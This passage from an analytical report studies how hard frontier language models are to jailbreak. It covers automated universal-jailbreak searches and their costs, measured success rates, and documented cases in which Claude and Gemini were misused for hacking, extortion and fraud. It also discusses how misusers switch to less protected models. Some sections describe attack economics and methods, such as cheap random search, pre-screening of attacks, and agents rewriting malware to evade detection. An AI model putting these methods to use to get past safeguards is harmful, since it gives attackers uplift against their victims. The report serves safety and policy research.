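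Biology was the exception, as FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in that field for any of the four models. This suggests that even the developers with weaker safeguards have given biology special attention. However, the automatic grader may have missed some universal jailbreaks. People who checked a sample of its verdicts found that it had missed 20 of 60 successful biology jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every request would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. The grader can't have missed that large a share of successes for every attack, because ten expert-guided attacks reached the threshold in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3.

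### What the expert added

The raw counts greatly understate how well the expert did per attack. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, or about 12 times the rate. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate was 46% for the expert's attacks and 1.8% for the random ones, or about 26 times. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in several fields at once.

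But an attacker needs only one jailbreak. Random search finds one for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58, so expert guidance can't save an attacker more than that on the search. Its main benefit would be a jailbreak that covers more kinds of request. Against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither the expert nor random search found a jailbreak.

The expert also did best where the random search did. Across the ten combinations of field and vulnerable model, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. FAR.AI concludes that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently and did not uncover new kinds. But the test limited the expert, whose 500 attacks had to cover 23 basic approaches evenly and were not tailored to any particular model or field.

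So automation replaces the skill of choosing among known methods, at least when the target is weak. Strong targets still require the skill of inventing a method that nobody has blocked yet, and FAR.AI's experiment didn't test that skill.

The toolkit also took a good deal of expertise to build. According to FAR.AI's announcement, anyone could find some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. But the researchers adapted most of them because they expected developers to have blocked the widely shared originals, and a novice would have to do the same. A novice would also need to know how to test efficiently. FAR.AI kept costs down by trying each attack on a few requests first and dropping the failures. Without that step, its cost estimate for Grok 4.5 rises from $102–$206 to $719–$954.

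The $58 therefore covers only queries to the model. It excludes the specialists' work on the toolkit and the cost of any accounts the developer bans. FAR.AI says that its figures compare how hard models are to break and are not market prices. A packager would probably want the toolkit, since a copy would let an unskilled buyer search for jailbreaks at close to FAR.AI's prices. FAR.AI has published its results without the operational details.

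### Occasional answers from hardened models

A universal jailbreak is hard to find. A test of Anthropic's models that began in June 2026 looked instead for any harmful answer, and found many. The expanded edition of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from insults and misinformation to cybercrime. The attackers were small open-weight models with their refusals removed, and no human expert steered them. Franco counted an apparent success only if at least four of five language models, each from a different company, confirmed it.

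All three targets faced two kinds of automated attack on every request. One kept searching and adjusted to the target's replies. The other made a single attempt and got no feedback.

| Target | Success rate, both attacks | Share of attempts that got any reply | Success rate among replies, repeated search | Success rate among replies, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.72% | 56.1% | 9.74% | 0.69% |
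| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 91.0% | 10.13% | 3.07% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 76.4% | 12.07% | 9.50% |

Fable 5's advantage against repeated search came mostly from giving no reply. When it did reply, it was about as easy to break as Opus 4.8. The reason for the advantage matters to a developer trying to understand the model's weaknesses, but an attacker gets nothing from an empty reply.

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst overall. Franco used a newer attacker model against it, which may explain part of the difference. Franco stands by the direction of the result but not its size. Whether Fable 5.1 ranks below Opus 4.8 also depends on how many judges have to agree, but Fable 5 did best under every agreement rule.

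Fixed attacks that did not adapt to the target's replies almost never worked. Franco ran about 47,000 of them against both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and no more than 0.2% succeeded against either. Someone who relies on old jailbreaks copied from the internet should expect similar results.

This is compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find any jailbreak of Fable 5, because FAR.AI was looking for one attack that works on most requests in a dangerous field, while Franco counted isolated successes on requests of every kind. Many of those requests fall outside the areas that Anthropic protects most heavily. In cybersecurity, the success rate was 0.28% for Fable 5 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1, compared with 9.24% for Opus 4.8. But attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 45.6% of the time when the request concerned psychological manipulation.

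Franco concludes that even the best models "remain reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. "Reliably" is a fair word for a developer counting harmful answers across millions of conversations, but less so for a misuser who needs particular answers. Repeated search broke Fable 5 on 5.02% of requests. At that rate, someone with the 60-request project described earlier would get about three of the 60 answers. Franco did not model a developer's full set of filters and account monitoring, which would lower the rate. The measured rate could also be too low, because the judges saw only the replies that an earlier automatic check had flagged.

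Two newer models, both from November 2026, show a similar range. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates that a single jailbreak attempt has a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance on biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, the figures are 5.7% and 6.2%.

Rates this low would deter a person typing by hand more than a program. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, 100 attempts would produce at least one break about 76% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one attack will probably resist similar ones. Each failure also gives the developer another chance to notice the account. Persistence still clearly helps people. In a public Gray Swan contest in late November, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards more than 157,000 times, but only 1,179 of them,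 about a quarter, had any success.

### Why finding nothing proves little

FAR.AI's finding of zero successful attacks on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol limits how common working attacks can be, but it doesn't rule them out. If a share *p* of all possible random combinations would work, the chance that 1,000 random attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^1,000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so working attacks could be as common as one in 330 without making the result very surprising. By similar reasoning, FAR.AI's floor of about $14,200 is the least that a random searcher would probably have to spend, given how common working attacks could still be.

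The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. If only one in a million were a universal jailbreak, there would still be about 100 of them, and a test of 1,000 combinations would miss them all 99.9% of the time. Finding one at random would take very many tests, but somebody might still find one through luck or good judgement.

The floor also applies only to this way of searching. FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, and its chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not as hard as it could have been. In its announcement, FAR.AI described the result as "not a certificate of safety."

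Experts have built stronger automated attacks, and in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute showed that one can defeat strong filters. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's red team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. A new attack method can suddenly make jailbreaking much easier, even if the model and its safeguards haven't changed. How much it helps novices depends on whether the experts keep it to themselves. The institute's staff have every reason to do so, but a criminal might sell it.

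### Does a jailbroken model stay useful?

Neither Hagendorff and colleagues nor FAR.AI systematically checked whether the harmful answers were correct. A jailbreak can make a model much less accurate, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) compared models with and without jailbreaks on questions with known answers, and found that some jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 91%. How often a jailbreak got past refusals did not reliably predict how good the answers were. More capable models lost about as much accuracy as weaker ones, which gave some reason to hope that the loss would persist as models improved.

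Newer models have weakened that hope. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% at its highest thinking setting. Even after a jailbreak, it beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's score by only about 2%.

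Both studies can be right about the models they tested. A complicated jailbreak gives the model extra work, and a weak model may fail at that work before it reaches the question, while a stronger model has more ability to spare. Zhu and colleagues found that more elaborate jailbreaks generally caused larger losses, which fits this explanation.

However, their figures are for a skilled attacker. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, and for each one the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score. No single way was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks, so a novice who used only one would usually get less out of the model. A packager could do this tuning once for all its customers.

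The loss also depends on the task. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recalling facts about biology and 21.8% on GPQA, which requires more reasoning. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost an average of 40% on an agentic task, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss in their safety cases. The advice is clearly sound for factual questions, but the loss may still be large on long tasks.

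## Who misuses language models, and how skilled are they?

Jailbreak tests show what a determined attacker could do, but not who misuses models in practice. Developers and security companies have published detailed accounts of some real misusers, mainly hackers, fraudsters and propagandists. Many already knew how to commit the crime and used a model to do it faster, while a few apparently knew very little. Failed jailbreaks rarely seem to have held them back, although such accounts would rarely include anyone the safeguards stopped completely.

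### Four hacking campaigns that used Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic described four hacking campaigns by very different people, none of whom used its most heavily protected models.

| Who | Skill they already had | What Claude supplied | How they got access to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A French-speaking hacktivist working alone | Uncertain | Attack code, automated study of targets, and help with a search engine for stolen personal data | Stolen API keys |
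| Data thieves linked to ShinyHunters | Experience of theft and extortion | Searches for exposed passwords and keys, exploration of victims' networks, copying of data | Stolen API keys for at least some of the work |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | University courses in computing, and one internship at a security company | A continuous search for software flaws, malware, and surveys of possible targets | Anthropic does not say |
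| A Russian espionage group | The experience of a state-backed group | Phishing, rebuilding of malware, sorting of stolen data | Anthropic does not say |

The hacktivist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. With Claude's help, the hacktivist developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, and used it successfully on at least four sites. The hacktivist stole about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, some of which included people's political opinions, and put the stolen material and data from earlier breaches into a search engine that let anyone look up people linked to a political movement by name.

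Anthropic says that AI is turning "low-level" hacktivists into serious threats, but it doesn't say what the hacktivist in this case could do without help. This person may not have been a beginner. They had built a scanner to find API keys that companies had accidentally made public, and a system that spread the work across those keys to blend in with the owners' traffic. A model may have written the code for both, but a beginner would still have had to come up with the ideas.

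ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. One suspected affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. According to Anthropic, such operators often didn't understand the networks they had broken into and left the details to Claude, so it replaced some of the skill they would have needed as well as saving them time. But they already knew which data was worth stealing and how to make money from it.

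The two students were studying at a university in Hunan. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Their group targeted about 50 organisations and had Claude look for software flaws around the clock, even while its members were away. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, which it confirmed in its own lab, and more than a dozen possible flaws in network devices in one month. Of the four cases, this is the most worrying for anyone who relies on expertise being scarce, because the exploit-kit trade depended on a small supply of new expert work, and a group that included students was apparently producing such work continuously.

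The Russian group probably needed the least help. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a team of Russian state hackers. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and spent several days taking apart the software of a military drone's vision system. It used custom malware alongside DarkSword, the iPhone exploit kit described earlier. Claude mainly helped it work faster. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the product no longer recognised it, so the group lost much less time to each detection.

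Anthropic does not describe a jailbreak in any of the four campaigns. Claude may have treated many of the requests as ordinary programming or security testing, which it often helps with.

### Two criminals working alone

In an earlier case, described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), one criminal used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and extort money. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped during the break-ins and sorted the stolen data. It also studied victims' finances to work out how much to demand, usually between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

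The criminal had given Claude a file of preferred attack methods and rules for choosing targets, which suggests a good knowledge of cybercrime. The criminal got past Claude's safeguards, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that this took much technical skill. Anthropic stopped the campaign by banning the accounts.

*Six Minutes to Compromise*, by TrendAI (part of the security company Trend Micro), draws on more than 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking fraudster who used a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini in March and April 2026. He controlled eight hacked computers at a dental clinic. When firewalls began blocking his connection to them, he told Gemini in Russian to move the control system to a new server. The new system was running in six minutes, and he did none of the debugging.

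TrendAI's headline finding is that the fraudster did "just 11% of the work himself". That figure is his share of the text in the logs, and anyone who gives a coding agent short instructions will write much less than the agent does. The figure is unreliable even as a measure of text, because TrendAI also says that the AI produced twelve times as many words as he did, but a split of 89% to 11% is only about eight to one. TrendAI's estimates that Gemini did all the coding and 90% of the debugging are more relevant, but it doesn't explain how it measured them. It also says that an experienced developer could have written the control software within a day. Gemini was therefore replacing fairly ordinary programming skill, which the fraudster may not have had.

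TrendAI's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* calls its subject low-skilled, but he had spent five years posing as an American patriot to run a Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers. His costs were close to zero because he used 73 API keys that were probably stolen. With Gemini's help, he cracked the passwords of 29 website administrators, got into at least one company and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallets. But his chatbot for subscribers was broken when the researchers examined it, and his plan to promote a new cryptocurrency collapsed before it brought in meaningful money.

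This man's business was not very successful, although TrendAI concludes that a successful criminal business "no longer depends on skill and experience". In one attempted break-in, Gemini used a collection of stolen passwords to find a company's internal administration page. The attempt failed because the session grew so long that the model lost track of the task. A skilled hacker could probably have continued by hand.

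The logs also show that Gemini refused to build a program that would spread itself across a network, and that he moved on to something else when he couldn't get around a refusal. Of these cases, his gives the most direct evidence that a misuser's limited skill at jailbreaking prevented something harmful. On other occasions, though, Gemini refused a step and then suggested how he could do it manually.

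### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

Anthropic concludes from its 2026 cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers," citing the hacktivist, the financially motivated thieves and the Russian espionage group. The Russian group is poor evidence, since Russian intelligence had skilled hackers long before it had language models. The thieves are only partial evidence, because Anthropic describes several of them as advanced. The hacktivist's ability before using language models is unknown.

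Anthropic also says that its cases are not typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A beginner who asked for ransomware and got something that didn't work would not have appeared in the report, and neither would an expert who escaped detection.

The attacks were also less sophisticated than the slogan suggests. Anthropic says that they relied on familiar methods such as phishing, stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and that none depended on an entirely new technique. But one person could now do much more. The thieves completed some break-ins within hours, and individuals handled dozens of victims at once, so it would be safer to say that large campaigns no longer need many people.

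Anthropic's 2025 report gives better evidence for its claim. A seller in Britain offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200, with features that hid it from security software. Anthropic judged that the seller couldn't have programmed the encryption or the hiding methods without Claude. It also found North Korean workers who had got remote programming jobs at Western companies under false identities to earn money for their government. They apparently couldn't write basic code, fix errors or send a professional email without help, yet their employers were satisfied. North Korea previously spent years training such workers.

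Anthropic inferred their lack of skill from their requests, and people often ask a model for help with things they could do themselves. But someone who needs step-by-step help with routine tasks every day is probably not an expert. In both cases a model replaced skill, but only the ransomware seller asked for something plainly harmful. About 61% of the North Koreans' activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps, and much of the rest was other programming and interview practice. A model could not have refused these requests without also refusing honest programmers, so the North Koreans had little need for a jailbreak.

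In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score out of 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Users' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28) and accounted for about 8% of its variation.

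The score measures how much attention an account deserves, not whether its attacks worked, so the weak correlation doesn't mean that beginners did as much damage as experts. The researchers also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably excluded many beginners who asked a few hopeless questions and left. Removing unskilled, low-risk users from a sample makes skill look less important than it is. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

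Their figures on what people asked for are easier to interpret. About two-thirds of the banned users asked for help writing malware, but only 54 of the 832 used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Most of the banned users wanted help preparing an attack, and relatively few used Claude for the difficult work that follows a break-in.

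### What criminals say on forums

Forums give a better view of people whose plans fail. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied discussions of AI in the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of criminal forums. Their main sample contained 97,895 threads from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025, and they analysed about 3,200 of these closely. They found that criminals rarely used AI to overcome a lack of skill. The people who benefited most could already program, and they mostly used chatbots to save time on generic code.

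Beginners had less use for AI than one might expect because ready-made tools for cybercrime were already available. A working script for attacking a website is more useful to a beginner than new code they can't repair. Forum users repeatedly said that a person needs to understand programming to notice and correct a model's mistakes. Newcomers also valued the friendships and status they gained from learning among other hackers, which a chatbot could not easily replace.

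AI made more of a difference in businesses that depend on volume, such as spam websites, networks of fake social media accounts and romance scams. Even there, people spent a lot of time editing the output and avoiding detection, and some of the schemes they described earned only a few hundred dollars a week.

Hughes and colleagues also provide rare evidence on how long jailbreaks keep working. Forum users had some early success jailbreaking the main commercial chatbots, but after late 2024 they became frustrated that methods were harder to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. If one new jailbreak appeared each month and lasted a week, *t* in the earlier formula would be about 0.23. This estimate applies best to openly shared jailbreaks, and one hidden behind a paid service might last longer.

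The researchers then added discussions up to 10 July 2026 and analysed 575 threads from the larger sample. Criminals had begun using Claude widely for programming in January, around the same time as legitimate companies. Most still used it for generic work, and beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. Jailbreaks had become more elaborate. People often announced a finished project built with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

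Research based on forums can miss some misuse. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability, yet the Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's report apparently found several. State hackers and organised gangs have little reason to discuss their methods on such forums, and anyone with a profitable technique has good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that because AI is such a popular topic, sellers would advertise real successes to win customers and admiration. This is a good argument about tools for sale, but it applies less well to people who use AI privately.

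A separate study of fraudsters gives similar results. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divided discussions on a dark-web forum into six stages of fraud. Talk of AI was concentrated in the stage concerned with capabilities. The two stages that cover carrying out the fraud and extracting the money contained only 8 AI-related events out of more than 1,000. The study concluded that its findings only partly support the common view that AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime. However, it measured talk about AI rather than use of it, and fraudsters may say less about the stages in which they take people's money.

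### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

The Cambridge data end just before AI-assisted attacks became more common. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the increase affected several sectors as attackers delegated more work to machines.

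Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency attributed the rise to attackers using software frameworks that direct AI agents through an attack. These frameworks were originally built for people who test their own organisations' defences. The attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. One framework was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using it. The frameworks package hacking skill, and a person who runs one on an open model may never need to jailbreak anything.

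The NCSC's description supports the idea that AI mainly saves attackers labour. The agency said none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new, and the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. The agency also said the frameworks contributed to "an uplift in capability". This fits its other remarks best if it meant that attackers could carry out more attacks with known methods.

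It is hard to tell how large the rise was. Martin gives no figures, and earlier reports were more cautious. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were issuing record numbers of patches but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Six weeks later, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. The statements are compatible if many attackers were using AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. The evidence may also have changed during November. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reported that by 1 December some companies couldn't keep up with attacks and that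 AI was being blamed, though others in the industry disagreed.

The warning also contains little information about how skilled the new attackers were. The NCSC's technology chief was concerned about "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" in an earlier warning about AI and software flaws, quoted in The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. In its 2026 annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, the agency expected AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency. Neither prediction depends on many beginners becoming hackers. The frameworks could still bring in some less experienced people because they automate work that used to require practice.

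### What held these people back

In the four Claude campaigns, the 2025 extortion case and the Gemini fraud, only the fraudster visibly ran out of ways to get past a refusal, and only for some of his tasks. Anthropic's 2026 report also describes a pro-Russian media operator in the Central African Republic who wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The refusal may well have protected those people, but the propaganda operation continued until Anthropic removed the account.

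For some, access to a model was a bigger obstacle. In 2024 North Korean hackers who distributed malware through fake job interviews created four Claude accounts. Anthropic reported the following year that its automatic systems had banned two immediately and that the hackers had abandoned the others without sending a request. In 2026 a Russian-speaking extortionist attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, and failed every time. The hacktivist and the ShinyHunters affiliates got access by stealing keys.

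Others had a working model but couldn't get the results they wanted. A French advertising company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but Anthropic found that most of those it identified attracted little visible interest from real readers. The Gemini fraudster also had trouble turning output into income, as did the forum users who couldn't sell their finished projects.

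Motive is impossible to judge from these cases, because everyone in them wanted to do something harmful or illegal. The cases also don't show how many people gave up after a few refusals, since investigators have little to write about someone who never gets useful help. Some of that missing evidence comes from the forums, where Hughes and colleagues found frustration among users. This suggests that safeguards were putting off at least some low-skilled users, even though better-equipped criminals carried on. Many of the frustrated users turned to jailbreaks for open-weight models, but they found those models slower and much less useful.

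## Do misusers switch to less protected models?

Displacement is a misuser's switch from a hardened model to a less protected one, as when the forum users gave up on jailbreaking commercial chatbots and tried open-weight models. It can make a skill barrier look successful to the developer, who sees less misuse in its logs, even though total misuse falls very little. Those forum users lost a good deal by switching, but other misusers have lost less.

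### A bird flu researcher on Claude's weakest models

In May 2026 Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the United States had spent several weeks using Claude to study highly pathogenic bird flu, including how the virus adapts to mammals. Roughly half of people with confirmed infections die, but the virus doesn't yet spread efficiently between people. The research could help scientists recognise a more contagious version early, or help someone create one. The researcher hid their location and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude.

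Anthropic's biology filters block this kind of work on its stronger models, so all the researcher's exchanges were with weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic began retiring it, Haiku 4.5. The research went ahead, but Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help with analysing data and planning studies, and that a more capable model would have helped substantially more.

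A more capable model was available. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index of general ability on which Haiku 4.5 scores 143. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores almost 152. The gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index doesn't measure skill in virology, and the researcher may also have used models that Anthropic couldn't see. But if Anthropic saw all the models the researcher used, this person stayed with a familiar product when a stronger, less protected one was free to download.

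### Zhipu gives up on Fable

Zhipu, a Chinese AI company known abroad as Z.ai, switched more effectively. It was trying to improve its own models by illicit distillation, secretly collecting another model's answers on a large scale and training on them. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles. Its staff first tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities, but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the results too poor.

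They moved to another American company's leading model and to Claude Opus 4.6, which they used mainly to grade the other model's answers. According to Anthropic, they chose these models because they judged the safeguards weaker, although it doesn't explain how it learned their reasons. Zhipu was also an unusual misuser. It had expert staff and could rotate through hundreds of fraudulent accounts, so its experience is weak evidence of what someone working alone would do after a refusal.

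Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that by October GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking tasks. Nobody has shown how much the copied answers contributed. Still, the case shows how displacement can harm people far beyond the original switch. Safeguards don't carry over to a distilled model, so abilities copied from a weakly protected commercial model can end up in an open-weight model that anyone can run. Blocking questions about hacking may not prevent this. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even if the copied conversations contained little about either subject.

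Some misusers hardly need to switch, because they already use several models. A Chinese studio that ran fake dating apps used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, and other companies' models to suggest short replies and make pictures. A Chinese military researcher who was building software for electronic warfare used both Claude and a model running on a private network. The platform that rerouted scientists' refused requests switched models for them automatically.

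### No recorded misuse, with one exception

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers nine months, records only one case of misuse on Fable or the Mythos models, which was illicit distillation. One would expect this if the safeguards on those models drove misusers elsewhere.

This might also be because the models were new and had fewer users. Fable was on sale for less than three of the nine months, and foreign users lost access for part of June. The general public could not use Mythos. Some of the campaigns in the report had probably settled on older models before Fable existed.

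Anthropic is also reporting on its own safeguards and has an interest in showing that they work. It chose notable cases instead of publishing rates, so nobody outside the company can compare misuse per user on Fable and Opus. A comparison over the same weeks would be much better evidence, especially if Anthropic also tracked whether people whom Fable refused then went to Opus, though even Anthropic can't track those who leave for a competitor.

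Some weak outside evidence points the same way. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described an investigation by OALABS Research into a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies. The hacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, neither of which is among the most protected models, but newer ones may not have been available at the time.

### How much a switch undoes

Suppose a hardened model would give a misuser an uplift of *U*ₚ if its safeguards failed, and the best less protected model gives *U*ₛ. If a share *d* of the people whom the safeguards block switch to the second model and the rest give up, the average uplift that hardening prevents per blocked person is

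*U*ₚ − *d* × *U*ₛ

With invented values of 10 for *U*ₚ and 7 for *U*ₛ, hardening prevents 3 units per person if everyone switches and 6.5 if half do. A developer that ignores displacement would count all 10 units as prevented.

The cautious assumption is that all misusers switch to the best unprotected model. Hardening then reduces their uplift only by the difference between that model and the protected one. Once an unprotected model catches up, hardening no longer limits what a determined misuser can do. By then, the protected model's developer will usually have released a stronger one, and hardening that model limits misusers again. Hardening therefore delays misusers' access to each new ability but doesn't prevent it permanently.

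A misuser's best alternative may be another commercial model rather than an open-weight one. FAR.AI cheaply found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 but found none for Fable 5, and Zhipu's staff moved from one commercial model to others. If a rival sells an equally capable model with weak safeguards, misusers lose almost no capability by switching, even if open-weight models are far behind.

A rival can still strengthen its safeguards, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The open-weight lag is therefore roughly the longest delay that hardening can achieve, and only if every company with a model more capable than the open-weight ones protects it well. Each company has less incentive to do so because it can say that its own safeguards make little difference while a competitor's are weak.

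### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the lag between open-weight and closed models as a length of time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines it as the open-weight model's release date minus the earliest date by which any closed model had scored at least as well.

This measures how old the matching closed model is, but not how far ahead the best closed model is. In June 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index of general ability and matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5, which had just come out, scored 60.

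The most recent estimate, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. For hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results from the UK AI Security Institute's own tests.

| Source | Date | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
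| UK AI Security Institute | December 2025 | General tests and long tasks | 4 months on general tests, up to 8 on long tasks |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Ergo |

The lag seems to be three to four months in general ability and about half a year in hacking. The estimates use different tests, so we can't tell from them whether it is shrinking. AISI found that the hacking lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Barry's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's new range.

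The longer estimates may be more relevant to misuse. The UK AI Security Institute suggested that open-weight models may look better on popular tests because their developers optimise for those tests, or that the models may have more trouble with long tasks. Serious projects usually involve long tasks.

Safeguards on the open-weight models are a minor obstacle. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused during ten tasks that involved building a working attack. CAISI notes that its results understate how easy the model is to misuse, because users can also remove the refusals.

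### What the delay is for

The UK AI Security Institute accepts that safeguards won't prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so it becomes harder to ensure that every such model is well protected. Strong safeguards on the leading models can still delay a dangerous ability from becoming cheap and widely available.

The institute's "adaptation buffer" is the time between when defenders learn of or anticipate an ability and when malicious people can use it in practice. During that time, society can put the ability to good use, strengthen its rules and make itself harder to harm. The buffer can be longer than the open-weight lag, because defenders may see an ability coming before any company releases it. The buffer's value depends on what defenders can finish before it ends.

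### Biology: little time for slow work

Even models from developers with weaker safeguards withstood FAR.AI's biology tests, so a misuser has fewer good commercial alternatives in biology and more reason to try an open-weight model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

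A person who switches probably loses little in textbook knowledge. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA, the test of difficult science questions, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. But scores this high hardly distinguish strong models, and the test covers physics and chemistry as well as biology. It also doesn't measure help with designing experiments, which is what the bird flu researcher wanted. None of the estimates in the table measures the lag in biology, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields.

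Scientists' behaviour suggests that the gap matters. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The researchers evaded Anthropic's controls, although their institutions could presumably have run an open-weight model without permission. They may have done so for convenience, but it would be an odd choice if open-weight models were just as good for their work.

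Even if the gap in biology is as long as the one in hacking, half a year is very little time to prepare for a new disease. Chikungunya, a virus some of the platform's scientists wanted to alter, has long been known and still has no licensed treatment. A gap of a few months can postpone a biological attack, but defenders would need many such delays in a row to develop drugs or vaccines.

Open-weight developers could extend the buffer by leaving certain harmful material out of their training data. The UK AI Security Institute cites early evidence that this can keep a model from learning dangerous abilities without damaging harmless ones. It is unclear how well the method works in practice, and developers may not want to use it.

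### Hacking: more use for a few months

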